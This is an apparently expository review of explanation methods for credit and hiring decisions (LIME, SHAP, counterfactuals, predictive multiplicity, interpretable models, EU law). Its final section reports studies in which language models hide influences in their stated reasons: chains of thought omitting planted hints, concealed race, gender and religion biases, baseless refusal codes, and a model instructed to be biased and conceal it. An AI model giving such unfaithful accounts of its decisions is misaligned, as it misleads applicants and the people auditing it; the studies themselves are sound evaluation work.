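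An applicant at 0.2 is refused a loan and receives the counterfactual explanation that she would have been approved at 0.26. She objects that such similar people should get the same decision. She is right, but neither should get a loan, so the model's mistake is to approve people at 0.26. From the conflict between the two decisions, she can prove that one of them is wrong but not which one.

LIME's explanation for someone at 0.6 is that the score falls as x rises. This person knows that it ought to rise, and the model is indeed inaccurate, because it estimates 0.8 when the truth is 0.6. But it approves the loan, which is the right decision. (A conflict with LIME proves even this much only if LIME's formula fits the model closely enough. Otherwise the formula itself may have the wrong slope.)

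For an applicant at 0.55, the anchor is that the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. This conflicts with the correct rule that people below 0.5 should be refused, so the model is wrong about some of her neighbours, but again not about her. If a correct rule did cover her, she could settle her case with just the rule, her data and the decision, and would not need the anchor.

Freiesleben and colleagues also found such a conflict in a real dataset of 1,000 German credit records. A decision tree refused someone who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. It is hard to see why asking for more should make a borrower safer. The researchers had searched all the refused applicants for the smallest such change, so the case is extreme. The tree was also a poor model, correct on about 68 percent of the test cases when approving everyone would have been correct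 on about 70 percent.

### Disagreement among equally good models

Predictive multiplicity, one of the three grounds for reversal that Freiesleben and colleagues accept, arises because developers make many choices that the data do not determine, including the random numbers used to start training. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that this is not a mistake by the developer. If a model makes any errors, other models can be equally accurate overall but make errors about different people.

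Suppose a bank trains 100 models by the same procedure, with equally good results, and for one applicant 35 approve the loan and 65 refuse it. There is only one epistemically correct decision. If it is approval, the 65 refusing models are wrong. If it is refusal, the 35 approving models are wrong. Nobody has to know which, because a model drawn at random from the 100 is wrong about her with a probability of at least 0.35 in either case. In general,

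Pr(wrong decision) ≥ min{ Pr(approval), Pr(refusal) }

provided that the data on file are correct. One hundred models are only a sample of those the bank could have trained, so the true figure might be a few percentage points higher or lower.

This probability applies to the draw of a model, not to the refusal she received. If refusal is correct, the 35 models that would have approved her are the wrong ones, and the model the bank used was right. So it would be a mistake to tell her that her refusal has at least a 35 percent chance of being wrong. The bank could also let the 100 models vote, and it would still refuse her. But it can no longer claim that its data are enough to decide her case, which is a strong reason for a person to review the decision and a weaker reason to reverse it.

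The scores behind the split matter too. All 100 models might put her between 0.59 and 0.61, which would make her an ordinary borderline case under a threshold of 0.6. Or they might range from 0.2 to 0.9, which would mean the bank knows very little about people like her.

When the models all agree, the result proves nothing about whether they are right. If all 100 refuse her, the formula guarantees only that the probability of error is at least zero. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, stress that models can agree and all be wrong. Their experiments combined several models and sent a case to a human expert if the combined prediction was close to the threshold or changed easily when they altered the input slightly. Far fewer wrong predictions escaped review than with a single model, while the number of reviews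 rose moderately.

Finding every equally good model is usually impossible, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes. But Frohnapfel and colleagues think a bank can estimate how much these models disagree by retraining its model several times with different starting points, settings or versions of the training data. The bank could hide disagreement by keeping only the models that agree, so Freiesleben and colleagues want the sample of models to be random and independent of the applicant's data.

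### Wrong data and ignored evidence

The case for reversing a decision based on wrong data assumes that the model is right, which the bank can hardly deny while it still uses the model. Freiesleben and colleagues, like Huang and Grote, recommend showing people the data on file and letting them submit a limited number of altered versions to the model. The applicant could then find out whether an error affected the result before she spends time proving the error.

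Evidence that the model ignored is the only one of the three grounds that can reveal a normatively incorrect decision. If the applicant missed payments because of an illness that is now over, her recorded data may have warranted the refusal, but the full evidence does not. Some wrong refusals can't be shown to be wrong in advance, such as the refusal of an applicant with hopeless finances who would go on to win the lottery and repay everything.

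Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that the expected number of wrong decisions cannot rise when the best possible model takes more evidence into account. The theorem as stated is true for a threshold of 0.5 but not for every threshold. Suppose 62 of 100 similar applicants would repay, and the bank's threshold for lending is a 0.6 probability of repayment. The bank approves all 100 and is wrong about 38. New evidence then splits them into two groups of 50, with 29 people who would repay in the first and 33 in the second. The bank now wrongly refuses the 29 in the first group and lends to 17 people in the second who default, so it makes 46 wrong decisions instead of 38.

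The bank is still better off. A threshold of 0.6 implies that a default costs it one and a half times as much as a wrongly refused loan. Weighted this way, its mistakes fall from 57 to 54.5. So considering more evidence still leads to better decisions from the bank's point of view, but not necessarily to fewer wrong refusals.

It also assumes that the bank considers the same kind of evidence for everyone. Applicants choose what to send, and they will mostly leave out whatever counts against them. The bank usually has no model of how much an illness should change the estimate, so a member of staff has to judge.

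### Whether EU law gives access to this evidence

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, people in the EU arguably have rights to all three kinds of evidence under the GDPR, at least for solely automated decisions. The argument is strongest for data errors and ignored evidence. People can obtain a copy of their data, and Recital 71 calls for measures to correct inaccuracies. Article 22 lets them express their point of view, which would be pointless if the bank did not have to consider new information.

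The case for predictive multiplicity is weaker. The May 2026 paper by Freiesleben and colleagues relies on a broad reading of the right to an explanation and on the recital's call to minimise errors. In October, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the right of access does not extend to the scientific soundness of a scoring model. A bank could argue that disagreement among alternative models is a question of scientific soundness. The applicant could reply that she is asking how reliable the result is for her, not how good the model is in general, but she would have to persuade a court.

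Frohnapfel and colleagues find a different basis in the AI Act. They read its accuracy rules as requiring developers of high-risk systems to report performance for individual people as well as overall, and they propose measuring individual performance by how much models disagree. The bank or employer using the system would receive this information, but the applicant would not automatically receive it. It would help a conscientious loan officer decide which cases to review.

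### How well the assumptions fit credit and hiring

Many credit models are much simpler than the ones in the negative theorems. Some are points tables, and SCHUFA's new score uses twelve published criteria. Simplicity helps the applicant only if she knows about it, because F represents the models she considers possible, not the model the bank uses. If a bank keeps its simple model secret, an explanation of it can be as uninformative to her as one of a complex model.

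A little background knowledge can make an explanation of a points table much more informative. A points table is a sum of separate functions, one for each factor. Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP is uninformative even for such sums if each function could be a tree with unlimited questions. But SHAP is informative for models that give the same score to everyone in the same cell of a known grid. If a bank published its income bands, an applicant in the band from €30,000 to €40,000 would know that the share SHAP gave her income also applies to everyone else in that band. The Austrian court's expert asked for such intervals in CK's case.

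It would be similarly useful for the bank to guarantee the direction of an input's effect, for example that a higher income never lowers anyone's score. An applicant who is told that she would have received the loan with an income of €45,000 could then infer that any higher income would also have been enough. She cannot verify the guarantee from her own letter, but a regulator with access to the model can.

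Lenders also use models that add up hundreds of small decision trees. A sum of 100 trees, each three questions deep, is equivalent to a single tree up to 300 questions deep. If the applicant knows this limit, SHAP counts as informative. But the proof's guarantee that the explanation rules something out applies only to samples of more than about 2³⁰⁰ people, so it is of no practical use to her.

The negative theorems may be too pessimistic about ordinary models, because they concern what a recipient can infer with certainty, and most people are content with a good guess. Banks do not normally choose models whose outputs vary erratically around each applicant, so an applicant who assumes that her bank's model is fairly smooth will often be right. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning to future research. The experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that this reasoning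 is safer with LIME and gradients than with SHAP, at least for tabular data. Hiring systems that read CVs are harder to assess, because the framework of Günther and colleagues does not yet cover text.

Simplicity does much less to help people contest decisions. The model that approved everyone between 0.25 and 0.75 has one input and fits on a single line, yet its explanations did not reveal who had received the wrong decision. Simple models also disagree with one another. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that an applicant may have grounds to question a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved her. This applies equally whether the two models are points tables or neural networks. If the toy bank published its formula, the applicant could calculate every possible score, but she would need the bank's records of past borrowers to find out whether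 another formula would have predicted repayment equally well.

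## Laboratory tests of explanation methods

Researchers test explanation methods by running them on ordinary trained models and measuring how closely the explanations agree with those from other methods, with a second run of the same method, or with a known answer.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards granting it in another.

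The researchers then ran six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on models for tables, text and images. For each pair of explanations of the same prediction, they compared the k most important inputs:

agreement = (number of inputs on both lists) / k

One dataset described 4,937 defendants by seven inputs, which the models used to predict whether COMPAS rated a defendant high-risk. With k = 5, any two lists must share at least three of the seven inputs, so agreement cannot fall below 0.6 and this measure makes the methods look more consistent than they are. The order of the inputs is more informative. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, meaning that inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

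The methods disagreed more on a German dataset of loan applicants with 20 inputs, and severely on news articles, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to less than a tenth of their top eleven words. But LIME and SHAP shared 95 percent of the most important regions in photographs.

Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. For the toy bank's refused applicant, LIME gave the default record slightly more weight than income, while SHAP gave them equal weight. Both calculations were correct because the methods measure different things. The difficulty is deciding which explanation to give her. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86 percent of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

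### When the same method disagrees with itself

SHAP compares a person with other people, and programs usually save time by drawing a small random sample of them. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of sample matters. They ran SHAP five times on the same model and person, each time with a different sample of 100 people, and compared every pair of runs.

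The largest differences occurred in a dataset of 45,000 borrowers with ten inputs each. For a neural network designed for tables, the most important input differed in 42.9 percent of the comparisons. A more advanced way of choosing the 100 people reduced this to 32 percent. The SHAP values hardly changed, but several inputs had nearly equal shares, so small changes altered their order. The order matters for credit refusals because a notice lists reasons without the numbers.

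In one example, a model confidently refuses a loan to a woman called Alice. In the first run, the top three inputs are the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the loan's duration. In the second, they are her savings, her checking account and her credit history. Alice's case is unusual, since the leading input kept its place in about 96 percent of runs on the same German dataset with the same kind of network.

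Some of this instability comes from using small samples to save computing time. Explaining the results for 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or less than ten seconds each, and a bank that must justify a single refusal can use a larger sample. *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes a way to compute exact SHAP values for some neural networks, with proven upper and lower bounds if the user stops the calculation early.

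Stability alone is not enough, though. Hwang and colleagues also replaced the random sample with a few typical profiles, which made repeated runs much more similar. But for a decision tree, 89 percent of the resulting explanations differed substantially in their top three inputs from those based on the whole training set, compared with 6 percent for random samples. A bank that used this shortcut could give Alice the same answer every time, but to a different question from the one it claimed to be answering.

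### Tests with a known answer

To measure accuracy as well as agreement, *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) created artificial datasets in which only five or six of the 20 inputs affected the outcome. It then trained neural networks on them and measured how much importance each explanation method gave to the irrelevant inputs.

| Method | Simple sums | Curved effects | Inputs that affect one another |
|---|---|---|---|
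| LIME | 17% | 62% | 63% |
| SHAP | 16% | 41% | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 25% | 45% | 53% |
| Katakam's new method | 7% | 24% | 40% |
| Equal shares for all inputs | 75% | 75% | 70% |

All the methods did better than equal shares, but LIME did only slightly better on the harder tasks, as one would expect from a method that fits a linear formula.

The results probably understate how well the methods work. On the two harder tasks, the networks matched the label of every training case, including those Katakam had deliberately mislabelled at random, but classified only about 85 percent of new cases correctly. A network that has memorised noise may use irrelevant inputs, and an explanation that mentions them is then faithful. The comparison may also favour Katakam's own method, because the formula that defines the correct shares on these tasks resembles the one the method uses.

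Katakam compared five methods on two real datasets, one about income and one about credit card default. For each method, Katakam replaced the inputs it ranked highest with their average values, retrained the model and measured the loss of accuracy. The loss was almost the same for all five methods. This test measures which inputs matter across everyone in the data, so methods that do equally well on it may still give the same applicant different reasons.

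### Tools that generate reasons for refusing credit

The test closest to actual lending comes from FinRegLab, an American nonprofit that studies financial technology. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) used credit bureau data from 2009 to 2017 to train several models, from a simple logistic regression to neural networks and sums of decision trees with hundreds of inputs. They selected 3,000 credit card applicants whose estimated risk of default was above 10 percent and treated them as refused. Five companies and the researchers then used explanation tools to name four inputs behind each refusal, about as many as an American lender normally states.

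Nobody knew the correct answer, so Blattner and Spiess used two indirect tests. They looked for another applicant with similar values for the four named inputs and checked whether the model approved that person. If it often did, something else must have caused the refusal. They also improved the four inputs on the refused applicant's file to see how far her estimated risk fell. The results for the complex models were:

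| How the tool chose four inputs | Similar applicants approved | Refused applicants approved after the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest shares towards default | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

A tool can pass the first test by naming an input that is only correlated with the real reason for a refusal. Suppose a model refuses someone for late mortgage payments, but the tool names her high card balance. People with similar balances often pay late too, so the model will refuse most of them and the tool will pass. The second test partly makes up for this, because Blattner and Spiess also improved the inputs most closely correlated with the named ones. The SHAP tools in the first row always named inputs that had a larger effect than the correlated ones.

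The rule for choosing which factors to report seemed minor but had a large effect. Some SHAP tools chose the four largest shares in either direction, so their explanations could include factors that had counted in the applicant's favour. With these tools, the model approved between 15 and 24 percent of similar applicants. LIME did much better on the logistic regression than on the complex models. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues on a different question, LIME sometimes did better than SHAP, so a lender has to test its tool on the task it will perform.

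Even the good tools often gave different reasons. On the complex models, two SHAP tools of the successful kind shared an average of 1.8 of their four inputs. Counting related inputs as the same, such as several measures of late payment, raised the overlap to 2.25. Two lenders with the same model and equally well-tested tools could therefore send an applicant notices that share only about half of their reasons.

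The tools were worse at finding recourse. Blattner and Spiess asked for changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each applicant approved within a year. On average, the proposals for the logistic regression succeeded for 80 percent of applicants, though about a quarter of the suggested changes were larger or smaller than any in a year of real data. The proposals for the complex neural network succeeded for 27 percent of applicants and contained 137 changes on average. One tool got 98 percent of applicants approved by a model made of decision trees, but it needed 235 changes per person. For about a third of applicants, the proposed changes and the reasons for refusal had no input in common.

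These results support only the conclusion that some tools can identify inputs closely connected with a refusal, even in a complex model. They do not establish that the four inputs are the principal reasons the law requires lenders to give. The data provider had also hidden the names of many inputs, so the researchers could not test how lenders turn inputs into the phrases customers read.

### The choice of comparison group

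SHAP values vary with random sampling and with the deliberate choice of whom to compare the person with. The earlier SHAP values for the toy bank's refused applicant came from comparing her with all four types of applicant in equal numbers.

Suppose the bank compares her only with approved applicants, who all have sufficient income, a clean record and a score of 0.9. Giving them her income doesn't change their score, because her income is also sufficient. Giving them her default lowers their score to 0.5. Income now receives 0 and the default record receives −0.4. Other comparison groups give different results.

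| Comparison group | Average score | Share of income | Share of default record |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four types | 0.5 | +0.175 | −0.175 |
| Approved applicants | 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Refused applicants | 0.367 | +0.233 | −0.1 |
| People with a recorded default | 0.35 | +0.15 | 0 |

Her file, the model and the refusal are the same in every row, and every row is a correct set of SHAP values. In the last row, the default disappears from the explanation because it does not distinguish her from the people in the group.

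In this model, sufficient income never lowers a score and a default never raises one, so the bank cannot choose a comparison group that makes her income count against her. With only two inputs, hiding the default would leave the bank with no reason to give, but a bank with hundreds of inputs would have many other reasons available.

### When provider and recipient have opposed interests

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that this freedom defeats the purpose of the legal duties. They do not object to post-hoc explanations when everyone wants the same thing, as when a company and doctors develop a tool for detecting skin cancer. If three explanation methods disagree, the developers can learn something from each. But a bank that has refused a loan wants its decision to stand, and the applicant may want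 to use the explanation to contest it.

Their argument starts from the law's aims. An explanation can help someone contest a decision or do better next time only if it is true. But for a complicated model, there is no single correct answer to how much each input contributed, so many explanations are defensible. The bank chooses the method, its settings, the comparison group and the model itself, and it has a strong incentive to choose whatever is hardest to challenge. The applicant cannot object that the bank chose the wrong explanation, because there is no standard for judging which one is right.

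Several small experiments support the claim that there are many explanations to choose from. In the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Fewer than half of those that worked for a model made of decision trees also worked for a logistic regression, even when both models had made the same decision. On medical data, a linear model and a collection of decision trees agreed on 94 percent of predictions, but could still produce different SHAP values for a patient when their predictions matched. So a bank can influence its explanations by choosing between two reasonable models.

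The argument is more convincing for SHAP and LIME than for counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation might state that the applicant would have received the loan with €5,000 more income, and running the model once shows whether that is true. The bank can still choose the least embarrassing of many true statements, but it risks discovery if it invents a false one.

Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner must be able to run the model to check an explanation, and that an examiner who can run it should ignore the explanation and test the model directly for discrimination or other faults. This is good advice for a regulator looking for patterns, but it does not help an applicant who has only her letter. Bordt and colleagues also go too far in calling explanations useless to an examiner who can run the model. A stated reason gives the examiner a specific claim to test, and a false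 reason is evidence against the bank.

### Fixing the choices and proving the calculation

A regulator could remedy this by choosing the method and the comparison group before anyone applies. American lenders already have less freedom than the toy bank, because the CFPB limits their choice of comparison group. Blattner and Spiess provide some evidence that a regulator could go further. In their tests, the type of tool mattered much more than how each company had implemented it, so a rule that excluded the poor types would remove much of the variation.

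A rule prescribing the explanation method would stop a bank from selecting a convenient explanation for each customer. The prescribed explanation would still not be the only correct one, and the bank would still choose the model. The rule would also have to specify the people in the comparison group, or a way of drawing them that the bank cannot influence. Otherwise the bank could run SHAP with several comparison groups and send the result it liked best.

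Even with a fixed method, the applicant has to trust that the bank followed it. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to remove the need for this trust. The bank first publishes a commitment, a code that binds it to one model without revealing the model. With each decision, it sends the applicant a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical certificate that the committed model produced both the decision and the explanation. The bank and the applicant each contribute a random number, and the two numbers together determine which altered copies of her file LIME uses, so the bank can't keep redrawing the copies until it gets an explanation it likes.

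In the experiments on income and credit data, the bank's computer took at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof, and the customer's took 0.12 seconds to check it. The models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the tree-based models had five or six trees, whereas lenders may use hundreds. Larger models would presumably take longer.

The certificate shows that the bank calculated the explanation as promised, but a LIME explanation can still describe a complex model poorly. Researchers have produced harmless-looking explanations for models that used a forbidden feature, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot prevent every form of this.

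### What readable models cost in accuracy

Rudin would avoid these problems by using inherently interpretable models. She claims that they are about as accurate as black-box models on tabular data. This claim is now easier to check because researchers have compared the two kinds of model on many datasets.

The most successful type of readable model is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It adds up a separate score for each input, like a points table with many narrow bands, and usually includes scores for some pairs of inputs. Its main competitors are XGBoost and LightGBM, programs that add up many small decision trees. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the EBM had an average AUC of 0.9080 on 24 real datasets, almost the same as XGBoost, while LightGBM had 0.9094. For loans, the AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly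 chosen borrower who repaid above one who defaulted. At these averages, the EBM would put 14 fewer of every 10,000 such pairs in the right order than LightGBM would.

Other comparisons had similar results. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) found that an EBM with four well-chosen interactions between inputs ranked ahead of XGBoost at predicting quantities across a collection of tasks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 real datasets and found EBMs among the best at predicting quantities. It also found that methods designed to produce very simple models took much longer to train.

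Models lose more accuracy when they must be short as well as readable. Two shorter models in the first comparison trailed the leading ones by an average of 0.6 to 1.4 points of AUC, or 60 to 140 more misranked pairs in 10,000. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that models that add up separate scores also lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs. A bank would have to measure the difference on its own data, because an average over many datasets can hide a large loss on one of them.

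For the toy bank, the loss would be zero. The best formula without the bonus for having both sufficient income and a clean record is

Score = 0.15 + 0.4·I + 0.3·D

It gives the four types of applicant scores of 0.85, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.15. Each score differs from the original by 0.05, but with a threshold of 0.6 every decision stays the same. A recorded default now lowers everyone's score by 0.3, so the bank could state a single figure that is true for all its customers.

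Even a readable model, such as a points table, can yield different principal reasons depending on the comparison group. But if the bank publishes the table, anyone can repeat the calculation with another group. Bordt and colleagues expected readable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this when the parties had opposed interests.

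## Tests of the reasons that language models give for their decisions

Readable models suit loan files and other data in tables, but they are of little use for CVs, cover letters or written insurance claims, which organisations increasingly use language models to assess. A language model can give reasons for its decision without a separate tool such as LIME or SHAP. If an employer asks one to screen an applicant, it will often write a few fluent sentences about her experience along with its decision. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

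Most applicants would find these reasons much easier to understand than SHAP values, but the reasons may not describe what produced the decision. People invent reasons too, as the shoppers with the identical stockings did. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits factors that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites factors that did not. An incomplete explanation can hide discrimination, and an unsound one can lead a rejected applicant to get a qualification that would have made no difference.

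### Planted hints

In the basic test, researchers change one thing in the input and check whether the model's decision changes. If it does, they look at whether the model mentions the change in its stated reasons. The early experiments mostly used test questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to these questions in 2023, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features systematically changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their chains of thought. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25 percent of the cases where they had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent.

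Both of these are reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that this training helps models disclose what influenced their answers. In their test, DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without the training.

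Young tested 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint that pointed to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to the answer it pointed to. This happened 10,276 times, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models.

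The figures of 25 and 70 percent, a year apart, are not directly comparable. DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 39, 59 and 75 percent in the three studies. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and the criteria for what counted as acknowledging them were broader. Comparisons within Young's study are more reliable. DeepSeek's newer model disclosed hints 89.9 percent of the time, against 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, and a newer Qwen model reached 68.3 percent, against 56.3 percent for an older one. This suggests some improvement, but two pairs of models are not much evidence.

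Employers and lenders may also show people only the final answer. In a rough keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 percent. An applicant who receives only the answer could therefore miss an influence that the employer or lender can read about in its own records.

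*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is reasonable if a faithful explanation can be incomplete, since the factors it mentions may also have affected the answer. But an applicant who wants to contest a decision needs to know about an omitted factor if it was illegal to use it.

### Predicting the next decision

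Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that planted hints will become less informative as models get harder to mislead. They tested instead whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decision about a similar case. The cases came mostly from real datasets on matters such as heart disease, income and employees who might resign, and the two cases in each pair differed in at most two features. Other language models acted as the observers. If their accuracy is A₀ without the explanation and A₁ with it, the gain is

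(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

An explanation that raises the accuracy of predictions from 80 to 86 percent has a gain of 0.3, because it corrects 6 of every 20 wrong ones. The gain was between 0.11 and 0.37 for the 18 models in the study, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model's explanations of its own decisions were also slightly more useful than other models' explanations of the same decisions. A model's own explanations therefore seem to contain some information that an outsider could not have worked out from the decision.

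However, between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The gain is an average over many cases, so a factor that changes only three decisions in a hundred barely affects it. An applicant could learn a lot about the main criteria from an explanation that still leaves out a small bias against her.

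### Hidden bias in simulated hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, looked for such biases in hiring. They changed the names on real IT CVs so that the same applicant appeared to be Black or White, male or female, and told the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. Gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. These gaps always favoured Black and female applicants.

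Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the justifications that three commercial models gave for their decisions. Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, never acknowledged either in its reasoning about the 63 CVs for which its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. Requiring the commercial models to reason before deciding did remove the gap when only the description of Meta's culture was added, but the gap returned when the models also had to be highly selective.

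Karvonen and Marks had to guess which factors to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated this step. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests factors that might matter, such as religion or a formal writing style. For each factor, a program produces two versions of many applications, and the model under test decides on both. The program reports a hidden bias if the factor shifts decisions significantly but the reasoning cites it in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision flipped.

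The researchers applied this to seven models from 2025, using real CVs and synthetic applications for loans and university places. All the gender biases they found favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic biases favoured minorities.

| Task | Hidden advantage for women | Hidden advantage for racial or ethnic minorities |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 2.8 to 5.1 points, in five models | 2.7 to 5.1 points, in five models |
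| Loans | 1.5 to 2.8 points, in five models | 2.0 to 6.0 points, in two models |
| University admissions | 2.6 to 6.0 points, in three models | 2.6 to 5.8 points, in four models |

In one example, two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, saying that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income, and approved the other, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt-to-income ratio. Each explanation looks sensible by itself, so a reader would have to see both to notice the problem. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in its reasoning in 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped.

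To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to be biased and to conceal it. The program detected 34 of 40 such biases and wrongly flagged none of the 40 biases that the model stated openly. The method's main weakness is that changing one factor may change others, since a new name can suggest more than gender. Some hidden factors may also be legitimate. The two Gemma models, for example, favoured loan applications in formal language, and a lender would have to argue whether that criterion is fair.

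A model whose responses mention race more often is not necessarily fairer. One race-related factor appeared in 67.5 percent of Grok 4.1 Fast's responses, compared with 6 percent of GPT-4.1's. Grok's responses sometimes mentioned such a factor only to call it irrelevant. The study still counts this as disclosure, so a response that falsely denied the factor's influence would pass the test.

### How stable these biases are

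Results for one model may not apply to its successor. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the applicant's name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points. The models from 2024 and later either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender. The models could answer only "yes" or "no", so the study did not test their reasons.

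A model with no overall bias may still treat individuals differently because of their names. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four recent open models with Indian surnames and found no significant difference between caste groups. But GPT-OSS-120B scored the same CV 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers chose this example afterwards from many comparisons, so it does not show how common such gaps are. The gaps occurred in both directions, so they do not appear in the average.

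The order of the applications also mattered. Roy and colleagues asked the models to choose between two CVs. All four picked the stronger one more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first.

### Reasons that the file does not support

Some false reasons are easier to detect because the application itself contradicts them. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 mortgage applications that American lenders had refused and showed four small open models two versions of each. One version gave the income level and minority share of the applicant's real neighbourhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian. The other gave the figures for a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. The applicant's finances were identical in both versions.

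Three of the four models refused the first version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7 percent of applications, against 34.0 percent with the White neighbourhood. The hiring studies found a gap in the opposite direction. The prompts stated the minority share as a number but contained no credit scores, and the researchers acknowledge that having so little other information may have exaggerated the effect of the minority share. Lenders are also more likely to use larger models than those tested.

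The models had to choose their reasons from the nine standard codes that American lenders report. When a model adapted for finance refused both versions of a Georgia application, it cited credit history for 52.6 percent of the versions with a Black neighbourhood and 45.9 percent of those with a White one. It had no information about anyone's credit history, so the reason was baseless in both versions.

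Another model, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions at nearly the same rate. But it gave the reason "other" in 51.3 percent of refusals for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, compared with 7.7 percent for the White neighbourhoods. An audit of approval rates would have missed this difference. An applicant cannot act on "other", and a lender that passed it on without further detail would probably break the American rule that reasons must be specific. Telling the models to comply with fair-lending law increased the number of comparisons in which "other" was significantly more common for the minority neighbourhood from 20 to 35 out of 60.

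Models also make mistakes about what a document contains. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from CVs and asked models to mark each qualification as present or absent. The models' detection rates ranged from 26 to 87 percent. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked models to choose among short profiles, mostly of films and people, and to name a fact that a rejected profile lacked. In about 32 percent of the specific complaints, the profile contained the supposedly missing fact.

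Rastogi then tested whether the remaining complaints had affected the choice by adding the missing fact and asking again. In one of three versions of the experiment, this changed the choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The other two versions showed no significant difference. If the same is true of job applications, an applicant should first check whether a stated gap exists, and should not count on filling it to change the decision.

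### Testing with altered applications

Outsiders can avoid relying on a model's reasons by submitting altered applications themselves. Finding a small bias this way takes many trials, because most pairs of applications get the same decision and reveal nothing. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White-named applicant gets an interview, and c the number in which only the Black-named one does. Gao and colleagues calculated

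χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If names make no difference, this value exceeds 3.84 only about one time in twenty. For GPT-3.5-turbo, b was 953 and c was 443, which gives a value of about 186. With 100 pairs instead of 24,024, the same bias would produce roughly four pairs of one kind and two of the other, and a value of about 0.2, which is too low for an auditor to detect the bias.

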